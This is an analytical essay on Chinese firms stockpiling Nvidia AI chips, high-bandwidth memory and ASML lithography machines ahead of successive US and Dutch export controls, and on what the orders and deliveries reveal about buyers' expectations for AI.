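# Chinese stockpiling of AI chips and chipmaking tools ahead of export controls, and what it reveals about expectations for AI

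## The goods, the export rules and what counts as a stockpile

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have also put controls on the machines. Chinese companies kept buying whatever remained legal, in unusual quantities and often just before the next restriction. They bought processors from the American company Nvidia, specialised memory for Chinese-designed processors, and chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. People have interpreted this buying in two ways. The buyers may have expected AI to reshape economies and military power, and wanted the means to build it while they could still get them. Or they may have done what any importer does when it expects to lose a supplier, whatever the product.

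### What the goods do

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nearly all the arithmetic in that work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, so designers fill the chip with thousands of small units that multiply at the same time. Accelerators differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, makes the conversion by comparing how many operations on 8-bit numbers each chip performs per second. On that basis, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e.

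Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) leaves out memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under US limits. It has roughly 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, and memory speed often matters most when running a model rather than training it. A stockpile of H20s is therefore more useful to a company running a chatbot than its H100e figure suggests.

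High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the accelerator so that data reaches it fast enough. To produce each new word, a simple language model has to read all of its stored numbers from memory. If those numbers fill 70 gigabytes, memory that delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second takes 20 milliseconds to supply them, which limits a single stream of text to 50 words a second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit is 5 words a second, however fast the accelerator can calculate. Serving many users at once shares each read among them, but the limit on each stream remains. Memory makers reach the higher speed by stacking memory chips, running thousands of connections vertically through the stack, and having it mounted millimetres from the accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, restricted HBM in *Foreign-Produced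 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), giving the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need as one reason.

Lithography machines make the chips inside both of these goods. The machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon disc (a wafer) with a light-sensitive coating. Chemical steps then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends on the light. Engineers write the smallest printable line as

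*line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* is a factor for the cleverness of the process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion DUV lithography prints with deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water, which bends the light more sharply than air would and raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives a floor of about 36 nanometres, so lines can repeat every 72 nanometres at best, and nearer every 80 in production. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, which gives a floor of about 10 nanometres even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33. No Chinese factory has received an EUV machine. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, US officials persuaded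 the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel an export licence for a machine intended for SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker.

"7 nanometres" is a marketing name for a generation of chips, not the exact size of any part of them. The densest wiring in this class repeats about every 40 nanometres. An EUV machine can print lines this close together in one exposure, but an older immersion machine has to split the pattern over two or more. The factory prints and etches every second line, then uses a second mask to print the lines in between. The finest layers may need three or four rounds. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC used this established method to bring its first 7-nanometre process into volume production in 2018 with immersion machines alone.

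Repeated passes take more time and spoil more chips. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each takes four passes on an immersion machine. The factory then does 40 exposures where an EUV machine would do 10, so it needs several times the machine hours for those layers, plus extra etching and cleaning between passes. Each pass must also land within a few nanometres of the previous one. If each of the 30 extra exposures spoils 1% of the chips, only 74 in 100 survive them. A factory without EUV therefore needs more immersion machines for the same output, so a large order for them can be ordinary production planning.

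The goods also differ in how long they hold their value. An accelerator in a warehouse loses value each year as faster ones appear, while a lithography machine can work for decades if its owner can get spare parts and service. HBM falls between the two. A stack is useful only when mounted next to a processor, so it loses value as the processors compatible with it become outdated.

### The rules, and how much warning they gave

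Under US export controls, a rule describes a class of goods, and anyone who wants to send those goods to China must apply to the bureau for a licence. The bureau reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first broad rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Restrictions on chipmaking items applied the same day, limits on the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories applied from 12 October, and controls on chips applied from 21 October (Thompson Hine, 2022). Most licence applications for advanced chips faced a presumption of denial.

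That rule covered accelerators that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Training a large model spreads one calculation across thousands of accelerators, which spend much of their time waiting if they cannot exchange results quickly. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slower than the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes a second (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by replacing the link-speed test with simpler measures of computing power. The bureau released it on 17 October 2023 with an effective date of 17 November.

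The main measure is "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The H800 scores the same because only its links to other chips were slower. The limit for data-centre chips was 4,800. The H20 scores under 2,400, which is why Nvidia could sell it in China.

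| Date | Measure | Time left for buying |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US licences, normally refused, for top accelerators and for equipment to make advanced chips | None for equipment; until 21 October for chips, on paper |
| September 2023 | Dutch licences for ASML's immersion models NXT:2000i and later | Shipments under existing licences until 1 January 2024 |
| 17 October 2023 | US rule extended to the A800 and H800; a companion rule covers more chipmaking tools | Until 17 November, on paper |
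| September 2024 | Dutch licences extended to the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Little: the US rule of 2023 already covered sales to some advanced factories |
| 2 December 2024 | US controls on HBM and on further chipmaking tools | Until 31 December for HBM |
| 9 April 2025 | US licence requirement for the H20 | None |
| 14 July 2025 | Washington promises licences for the H20 | Sales reopen in principle |
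| 15 January 2026 | US applications for the H200 move to case-by-case review | Sales reopen under conditions |

The Dutch rows cover machines that two governments were regulating. In the last months of 2023, ASML kept shipping its newer immersion models to China under licences it already held. However, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on 1 January that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i shipments in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. From 2024, ASML could no longer ship the NXT:2000i or any more advanced model to China, and could not ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to Chinese factories making advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *Despite U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions, ASML Reports Doubling of Revenue Share* (2024). Other Chinese factories could still buy those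 two models.

The US licence requirement for exporting NVIDIA's H20 chip to China remained in place in July 2025, but by NVIDIA's account the government assured the company that it would grant licences. The government had told NVIDIA of the requirement on 9 April (NVIDIA, 2025). On 14 April officials said it would last indefinitely, according to the company filing cited in MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025). NVIDIA announced the July assurance, and that it was applying to sell the chip again, in a blog post that Fortune (2025) dates to Monday, 14 July. The first licences came in August, according to the company's filing as quoted by Capital Brief, although Fortune (2025), covering the same quarterly results, put them in July. NVIDIA booked no H20 sales to China in that quarter, and by then Beijing had begun to discourage the purchases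 itself.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put a version of this into the regulations on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the newer B200. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. This cap gives each Chinese buyer a reason to ask for more than it needs.

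The formal windows in the table sometimes left time for a last round of buying, but Washington has repeatedly bypassed them by writing directly to the manufacturer. In August 2022, before the first rule existed, Nvidia disclosed that a government demand for licences had put about $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. In October 2023, a week after the new rule came out, it disclosed that officials had made the requirement immediate for its data-centre chips. The H20 letter of April 2025 left no time to buy. A buyer who had watched this would order when a rule seemed likely rather than wait for an announcement. CSIS points out that the US government has said since 2022 that it would update its chip controls every year, so buyers had good reason to expect new rules.

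A commenter on the 2022 rule asked for longer delays before such rules take effect. The US Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given users in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

### Four quantities, and three lookalikes

News reports call almost any large Chinese purchase a stockpile. Here the word means only goods bought for later use, beyond what is needed now. Deciding whether a purchase fits this definition requires distinguishing four numbers.

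A hypothetical cloud company has ordered 1,000 accelerators and received 700, of which 500 are running in data centres and 200 are still in boxes. The backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) is 300, and the idle stock is 200. If the company installs 50 chips a month and normally keeps two months' supply, 100 of the idle chips are ordinary working inventory. The other 100 may be a stockpile, but they could also be idle for another reason, such as a data centre still waiting for its power connection.

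A newspaper that learns of the order will report 1,000. Customs statistics, which cover declared imports but not smuggled goods, will show 700. The relevant figure for stockpiling is the 100, which hardly anyone outside the company can see.

These quantities differ widely in practice. NVIDIA reported that the April 2025 licence requirement kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter, on top of the $4.6 billion it had already sold. The undelivered chips reflected demand but never entered anyone's stock. For chipmaking tools, the wide gap is between tools delivered and tools installed. According to CSIS, the chief executives of ASML and the equipment maker ASM told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" tools they had bought ahead of need. CSIS infers that many of these tools were probably still waiting to be installed. US regulators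 treat such delays as normal. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified in December 2024 that moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory the buyer had always intended it for is not a new transfer. Under that provision, a tool that reached a Chinese warehouse before the controls took effect could be moved to that factory later without a new licence.

Installed equipment can also be part of a stockpile. A chipmaker may install a machine and run it at a third of capacity because an installed machine is easier to service and calibrate than one in a crate. Counts of installed equipment therefore need to be paired with utilization rates.

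Three ordinary things look like a stockpile from outside.

The obvious explanation for rising imports, other than stockpiling, is growing demand. If Chinese companies are renting out more computing power and serving more users, they will import more accelerators each quarter regardless of export rules. Where figures exist on data centre utilisation, computing rental prices and factory wafer output, comparing them with imports can distinguish growth from stockpiling. Stocks are accumulating if imports rise but use does not.

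Delivery of backlog is harder to spot because earlier orders show up as new sales. China's share of ASML's revenue doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, which looks like a rush to beat the Dutch rules. But according to TrendForce, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company was filling orders received at the end of 2022, after years in which it had been able to deliver less than half of what customers worldwide had asked for. Checking this explanation requires the order dates and the delivery rates for other countries over the same period. If customers elsewhere had received their machines first, China's share would jump later without any change in Chinese behaviour.

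The backlog explains why the machines arrived in 2023, but not why customers ordered them at the end of 2022, within weeks of the first big American rule. CSIS looks at equipment sales over several years and concludes that Chinese firms most likely moved purchases forward to beat expected controls. I don't think Dassen's account contradicts that, because a machine delivered from the backlog could also have been ordered as a precaution.

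Orders can also be inflated. When a supplier can't fill every order and rations its stock in proportion to order size, each customer has a reason to ask for more than it needs. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders will order 200. Supply chain economists call this shortage gaming, and it makes order books a nearly useless measure of need during a shortage. The signs are customers who cancel once supply improves, place orders with several distributors, or don't complain when deliveries fall far short of orders. Non-refundable prepayment suggests that an order is real, since few companies would pay it for chips they hope not to receive.

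### The spike and the dip

Front-loading means moving a planned purchase to an earlier date because a restriction is expected. It changes the timing of purchases but not the total, so purchases rise before the restriction and fall by the same amount afterward. The figures below are invented. Each series shows units per quarter, and buyers expect a restriction at the end of the fourth quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
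|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loading: deliveries | 100 | 100 | 140 | 160 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Lasting growth: deliveries | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 |
| Late backlog: deliveries | 60 | 60 | 140 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflated orders: orders | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflated orders: deliveries | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

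Suppose the front-loading company installs 100 units every quarter. It receives 40 more than it needs in the third quarter and 60 more in the fourth, so it ends the year with 100 spare units, enough for one quarter. It then buys less until it has used them up, and this dip exactly offsets the earlier spike. Lasting growth has no dip because no purchases were brought forward. In the backlog series, the dip comes before the spike because deliveries are catching up on a shortfall. The inflated orders spike and collapse while deliveries stay flat, so anyone who sees only the order book will mistake them for front-loading.

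Data that end at the fourth quarter are not enough to distinguish front-loading from a burst of growth. The third quarter's jump from 100 to 140 could be either. This is a drawback of the test, because most commentary on Chinese purchases appears during the spike.

A drop in deliveries is evidence of earlier stockpiling only if buyers are still free to buy. When a ban takes effect on schedule, deliveries fall to zero whether or not customers have stockpiled. The test is therefore of little use for Nvidia's A800 and H800 after October 2023, or for the H20 in the months after April 2025. It works better for goods that stayed legal after fears of a ban, such as the older immersion lithography machines for factories making less advanced chips.

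Growth can also hide the dip that follows stockpiling. With the same shifts added to the growing series, deliveries in quarters three to six are 161, 193, 86 and 121, and the fall is still clear. With shifts a quarter as large, they are 131, 148, 131 and 151, and the small drop could have any cause. And if buyers expect a new rule every year, they have no reason to run down the reserve after any one deadline. They keep it and add to it as their needs grow, so the dip comes only when they stop expecting trouble or run out of money or space. For several years, this pattern looks the same in the import figures as growth does, and only data on use can distinguish the two.

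### From purchases to beliefs

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A government or company that expected transformative AI within a few years would have strong reasons to collect accelerators, memory and chipmaking machines, almost regardless of price. What can purchases show about whether the buyers expected it?

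Stockpiling reveals less about expectations for AI than one might hope, because a company's decision to buy early depends on both how likely it thinks a cutoff is and how much it thinks a cutoff would hurt. A company that is nearly sure of losing its supplier will buy early even if the good is only moderately useful, while one that thinks a cutoff unlikely will do so only if being without the good would be ruinous. An outside observer can't tell the two apart by their stockpiles. Since the American rules made a cutoff probable and often close, companies could have made these purchases with quite modest hopes for AI. The purchases are evidence of a belief in transformative AI only to the extent that they would have been less likely without that belief.

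The goods differ in how much buying them reveals about expectations for AI. An accelerator has few uses outside AI and scientific computing, so buying one at least shows an interest in AI, though the buyer may only want it for a profitable advertising business. HBM is nearly as specialized. A lithography machine may only ever make chips for cars and washing machines, and according to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers shifted much of their effort to these older kinds of chip after the controls. Machines are the most durable of the three goods, but stockpiling them reveals the least about AI.

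It also matters who the buyer is. A cloud company answers to shareholders, while a state-backed chipmaker answers to planners who set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, before any of these controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's announced intent to lead the world in AI by 2030 among its reasons for acting. But a government can intend to lead in a technology without expecting it to remake the world, and many governments have announced the same intent for batteries.

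Chinese firms were also preparing for a cutoff before the current AI boom. After Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, Huawei built up several years' supply of American chips. According to Nikkei Asia reporting cited by CSIS, the memory maker YMTC started a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people working on it full time at its own sites and its suppliers'. No significant US export control applied to YMTC at the time.

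## Nvidia accelerators: what Chinese firms ordered and what arrived

Chinese internet companies have placed three large waves of orders with Nvidia since 2023, each for a chip that met the American limits at the time. Almost all public information about the orders comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The evidence on deliveries is better, because Nvidia reports its sales to investors. Executives at Tencent and Baidu have also answered analysts' questions about their chip reserves.

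### The A800 orders of 2023

The Financial Times reported on 9 August 2023 that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, or about $10,000 each, and the other $4 billion was for processors due in 2024, according to the Reuters account in Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). The A800 computes as fast as the A100, so by Epoch AI's conversion the 100,000 chips equal about 31,500 H100s (H100e). ByteDance alone had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, for about $700 million, and already owned 10,000 Nvidia processors, according to Data Center Dynamics.

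The companies had two reasons to hurry. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and they wanted their own large language models, which a Baidu employee told the Financial Times the company couldn't train without Nvidia's chips. The companies also feared losing the A800. In *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*, Li (2023) recounts a late-June Wall Street Journal report that the Biden administration might ban sales of the chip to China without a licence.

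Some of the buying probably came before that scare. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported in June that every leading Chinese internet company with a cloud business had already placed large orders. It put ByteDance's orders for the year above $1 billion, perhaps as much as all of Nvidia's commercial sales of these processors in China in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times figure of $1 billion for four companies combined, unless LatePost also counted chips due in 2024 or other models, such as the H800.

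Dealer prices are the best evidence of fear of a ban, because they moved within days. In the first half of July a dealer told the newspaper The Paper that the price of an A800 had risen 20% to 30% in about a week, to more than RMB 100,000 (about $14,000). The need for computing power doesn't grow that fast, so news of a possible ban is the likely cause. By late July distributors were asking RMB 250,000 to 300,000, though this range includes the faster H800. The dealer also told The Paper that nobody wanted to sell, so part of the rise came from traders holding back stock and reflects what they expected. The four big companies bought directly from Nvidia and paid far less.

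The October 2023 rule put the next year's orders at risk. Chinese orders for 2024 were worth more than $5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia had finished delivering the 2023 orders and was trying to ship some of the 2024 ones before the rule took effect. Because officials made the rule effective immediately, Nvidia had only about a week for early shipments. Lim does not say how many chips it shipped in that time. So the 100,000 A800s due in 2023 probably arrived, but most of the chips due in 2024 probably did not.

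The rushed shipments also show that a seller can cause a spike in deliveries. Nvidia stood to lose the sales, so it had its own reason to deliver early.

The reporting doesn't show how much of the 2024 order was a hedge against the ban and how much was ordinary planning. Nvidia had more demand than it could easily serve. Its spokesperson told Fortune that demand for the advanced chips was high, that the company was working to allocate them among customers in the United States and elsewhere, and that the controls would have no meaningful effect in the near term. Buyers facing such a queue have to order well before they need the chips, so ordinary planning could also explain an August order for delivery the following year.

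### The H20 orders of 2025

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. That was nearly as much as Nvidia's sales of all products in China in the year that ended on 26 January 2025, which came to $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue.

The Information tied the rush to a possible US ban. Nellis, writing for Reuters that April, reported that the companies had been raising their H20 orders because of booming demand for the low-cost models of DeepSeek, a Chinese startup. Running such models for customers requires fast memory, which is the H20's strength. The two explanations are compatible, since DeepSeek's success would lead the companies to want more chips and the threat of a ban would lead them to want those chips by spring.

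Nvidia's accounts show that it delivered only part of the order. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s and left another $2.5 billion unshipped. It told investors that it expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. Together these make $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion The Information reported.

The rough match between the two sources is encouraging, but their figures aren't directly comparable. The Information counted orders from January to March, while Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January. Some of the $4.6 billion may have filled orders from 2024, and some of the $8.0 billion may cover orders that customers had not yet placed. Nvidia was also campaigning against the controls and had a reason to give a high estimate of their cost. Taken at face value, the figures imply that Nvidia had planned to fill almost all the orders within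 about six months and delivered roughly three-tenths of them.

Nvidia's write-off after the ban helps to check this. Nvidia (2025) warned in April of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and the final charge was $4.5 billion. Such charges are based on what the goods cost, not on their sale price. Excluding the charge, Nvidia spent about 29 cents to produce each dollar of revenue that quarter. At that rate, the $10.5 billion of H20s it failed to sell over the two quarters would have cost it about $3.0 billion. The actual charge was larger, so even if the H20 was less profitable than Nvidia's other chips, the company had evidently built, or ordered parts for, a large share of them. Nvidia believed in these orders enough to commit billions of dollars to them, but this doesn't prove that the buyers needed every chip, since a supplier can believe an inflated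 order.

Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in computing power. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so this is roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each. Subtracting the $4.6 billion sold in early 2025 leaves about $13.4 billion for the previous fiscal year, or 79% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue that year. That share is plausible because the revenue also includes gaming graphics cards and other products.

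The $16 billion and $18 billion figures overlap only in part. The $16 billion covers orders from one quarter, most of which never arrived, while the $18 billion covers about a year of legal deliveries and excludes smuggled chips. Treating the $16 billion as imports, or adding the two figures together, would overstate what China received. The rest of the order did not follow later, and Nvidia booked no H20 sales to China in the quarter when Washington promised licences again.

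### What Tencent and Baidu said they held

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was the most open about reserves. On an earnings call a month after the October rule, he told analysts that Tencent had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, had been the first to order the H800, and had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its language model, Hunyuan (Tencent, 2023). Toh noted in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that Lau did not say when Tencent bought the chips.

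Tencent's accounts partly support Lau's description of its chip stock as good. Operating capital spending was RMB 6.6 billion (about $900 million) in the third quarter of 2023, more than five times the figure a year earlier, which the company attributed to processors and servers. But Tencent still wanted more GPUs. On the same call, a colleague of Lau's said that capital spending in 2024 would stay at about the same share of revenue, but would rise by around one percentage point of revenue if the company could get more of them.

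Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a similar claim six days later. On the *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), he said Baidu had a "substantial reserve of AI chips", enough to keep improving its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for the next year or two. He also expected the reserve, together with alternative chips, to be enough to run many applications, but conceded that difficulty in getting the best chips would slow AI development in China in the long run.

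Both men were reassuring investors just after a damaging rule, which is a reason to discount their tone. Their statements also don't show how much of the stock sat idle, because a cloud company's "inventory" can include chips already running in its data centres. Lau said the ban would hurt Tencent's ability to rent AI chips to cloud customers, so part of what Tencent bought was ordinary business capacity. Robin Li criticised unnamed rivals for selling computing power to startups that trained their own models.

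*Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training* (Sun, 2025) reported that eighteen months later, after the H20 ban, Lau again claimed "a pretty strong stockpile" and said that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train its models for "a few more generations". The supply had apparently not shrunk. The Information names Tencent among the H20 buyers, so it had bought more chips in the meantime. Lau also credited the fact that each generation now took fewer chips than expected. He said that Tencent had started to move away from what he called the American belief in the scaling law, the idea that better models require ever larger clusters of chips. Generations are therefore a poor measure of a reserve, because the number of chips each one takes changes with the company's plans.

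Lau said Tencent would use the chips first in advertising and content recommendation, where they brought immediate returns, and then to train language models. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025) likewise describes Tencent as deploying the stockpile in businesses such as advertising and games. *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* (Li, 2025) reports that Lau told analysts in August 2025 that the company had enough chips to train and upgrade its existing models and would not go "all-in" on buying more. This doesn't look like a frantic race for AGI, though Tencent is only one company and describes itself as cautious.

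By May 2025 Baidu's argument had changed. Its executives pointed to Chinese-made chips and more efficient software, according to Business Recorder's *Baidu says domestic tech will shield AI push from US curbs* (2025), which mentions no Baidu reserve. Baidu by then had a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun processors. Robin Li had estimated that the 2023 stock would last a year or two, so it would have run low between late 2024 and late 2025. The change may mean that Baidu had used much of the stock, or only that Baidu, which designs chips, preferred to talk about its own. ByteDance is privately held and has no public earnings calls, which leaves a large gap in the evidence, given the size of its orders.

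### Six million workstation cards

By the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies still could not buy Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, and sales of the H200 needed case-by-case approval. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the restrictions cut its share of China's data-centre AI chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Chinese companies turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful professional computers that falls below the American limits.

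Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 (full story in the Indian Express) that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards for over $35 billion, at about $11,400 each. Two sources said customers in China had ordered more than 6 million in all, and another said Nvidia could produce no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. Nvidia's factory capacity at TSMC is expected to go largely to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

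Bloomberg reported on 4 November that Chinese firms had ordered a total of about 6 million cards worth some $70 billion. Its sources expected tens of thousands of cards to arrive over the next four months, around 1% of the order. The earlier $35 billion figure covered three companies, and Reuters had already counted more than 6 million cards for all Chinese customers, so the two reports don't show that orders doubled in a fortnight, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* presents the $70 billion as an increase.

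According to UDN's *彭博：輝達大陸客戶訂購600萬顆晶片 未來4個月估獲交付僅1%*, a Taiwanese summary of the Bloomberg report, only two batches have confirmed delivery arrangements. Buyers expect several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February 2027. One large buyer has calculated internally that China's big cloud companies will have received about 700,000 by the end of 2027. These are the buyers' expectations, and Nvidia has not guaranteed them, according to Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026). At $11,400 each, 700,000 cards would cost about $8 billion, half the value of the H20s that Chinese companies ordered in a single quarter of 2025.

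A year earlier, in mid-2025, Nvidia had launched the RTX 6000D, a very similar chip that performs about as well. Large Chinese companies showed little interest and some declined to order it, because they thought it too expensive for what it could do and hoped that Washington would allow better chips. That hope has since faded, computing capacity has stayed scarce, and the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia no longer makes, has doubled in price in China, according to one of the Reuters sources.

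These companies compared the RTX 6000D's price with its performance and waited instead of buying it while they could, which suggests that they did not want computing power at almost any price. Beijing was discouraging some Nvidia purchases by then, which may explain part of the reluctance. It was only in late September 2026 that The Information reported signals that Beijing might permit the RTX PRO 5500. Still, the reasons Reuters gives for the earlier refusals are those of an ordinary customer expecting a better offer.

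### Why a rationed buyer orders too much

Chinese customers have ordered at least twice as many RTX PRO 5500s as Nvidia can make for everyone in 2027. Shortage gaming thrives in such conditions. Under proportional rationing, each buyer receives

*cards received = cards available × own order ÷ all orders*

Suppose two companies need 100 cards each, but the supplier has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. The second company then orders 200 as well, and each gets 50 again, but orders now total 400 cards for a real need of 200. Either company would lose cards by cutting its order and gain cards by doubling it again. Orders stop growing only when large ones become costly, for instance because the supplier demands a deposit, or because supply might improve and leave the buyer with everything it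 ordered. Chinese buyers have little reason to worry about supply improving, because so much of Nvidia's capacity is going to Rubin.

The same formula shows that an order total is weak evidence of need. If the three big companies had needed 300,000 cards and expected Nvidia to fill 10% of their order, they would have ordered 3 million. If they had expected 5%, an order of 3 million would mean they needed 150,000. If they had not expected rationing, they may have wanted all 3 million.

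The Reuters report mentions neither deposits nor cancellations, which would be the most useful signs of how much of the demand was real. The doubled price of the RTX 6000D suggests a real shortage, since people who pay that price are buying actual cards, although the price would also have risen because Nvidia stopped making it. Tansun Technology, a fintech company, disclosed a contract for 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s on 13 October and warned that shortages and controls could delay or reduce deliveries. Its unnamed supplier may have placed its own order for the same cards, in which case a count of Chinese orders could include them twice. Orders for twice the world's supply look heavily padded, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

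The H20 orders have a better claim to be real, since Nvidia apparently expected to fill nearly all of them.

Suppliers don't always ration chips in proportion to orders, either. Lau said Tencent built its H800 stock by ordering first. In July 2023 an industry insider told Tencent Tech News that talking to Huang in the United States was different from negotiating with Nvidia's China office. If a place in the queue decides who gets chips, companies will order earlier, and in the order book those orders look the same as orders placed to beat a ban.

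### Cards for running models

Three sources told Reuters that the Chinese companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, or running finished models to answer users' requests. Nvidia designs the H200 and B300 to be linked in the large numbers that training needs, but a chatbot's conversations are separate, and each can run on one card or a few. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Exame, so a model that fills 70 gigabytes would fit on a single card.

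An order for inference cards is weaker evidence of a belief in transformative AI than an order of the same size for training chips. The need for inference depends on the number of users, so a company whose services are slow or limited because it lacks inference capacity would want more cards whatever it expected AI to become in ten years. Training a larger model is closer to a bet on what AI will be able to do. An order for inference cards is also weaker evidence of stockpiling if the company uses them as soon as they arrive.

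But inference and training are connected, because a weaker chip that takes over chatbot traffic can free an H800 to train the next model. In November 2023 Lau said that Tencent would try to move much of its inference onto weaker chips so that it could keep most of its strong ones for training.

Chinese companies also have a reason to stress inference, because the US government cited the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer when it restricted the H20. The inference label may not show how a chip is actually used. People saw the H20 mainly as a chip for running models, yet TrendForce relays a report that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large AI model, possibly in breach of US rules.

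| Wave | Ordered | Delivered | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, August 2023 | About 100,000 chips ($1 billion) for 2023 and $4 billion of processors for 2024; the 2024 orders exceeded $5 billion by late October | The 2023 orders, according to the Wall Street Journal; an unknown, probably small, part of the 2024 orders | Not reported by chip model; Baidu and Tencent used their reserves to train their own language models |
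| H20, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | $4.6 billion in the quarter of the ban; almost $18 billion in all since the 2024 launch | Reportedly in a Tencent facility used for training; Tencent gave advertising and recommendation first call on its overall chip stock |
| RTX PRO 5500, autumn 2026 | More than 3 million cards (over $35 billion) by three companies; about 6 million ($70 billion) by all Chinese customers | Buyers expect thousands by the end of 2026 and about 700,000 by the end of 2027 | None yet; buyers plan to use them mainly for inference |

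## High-bandwidth memory and imported chip dies

Chinese companies that could not get enough Nvidia chips could turn to Huawei's domestic Ascend accelerators, but Huawei built most of those from foreign parts. An accelerator does its arithmetic on one or more dies, which are rectangles of silicon cut from a finished wafer. A packaging company mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wires them together. The Ascend 910B, which made up most of Huawei's output in 2024, has one large die and 64 gigabytes of HBM. Its successor, the 910C, has two of the same dies and 128 gigabytes.

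In 2024 only Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States made HBM in quantity. Huawei and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, were still developing a version three generations behind the newest.

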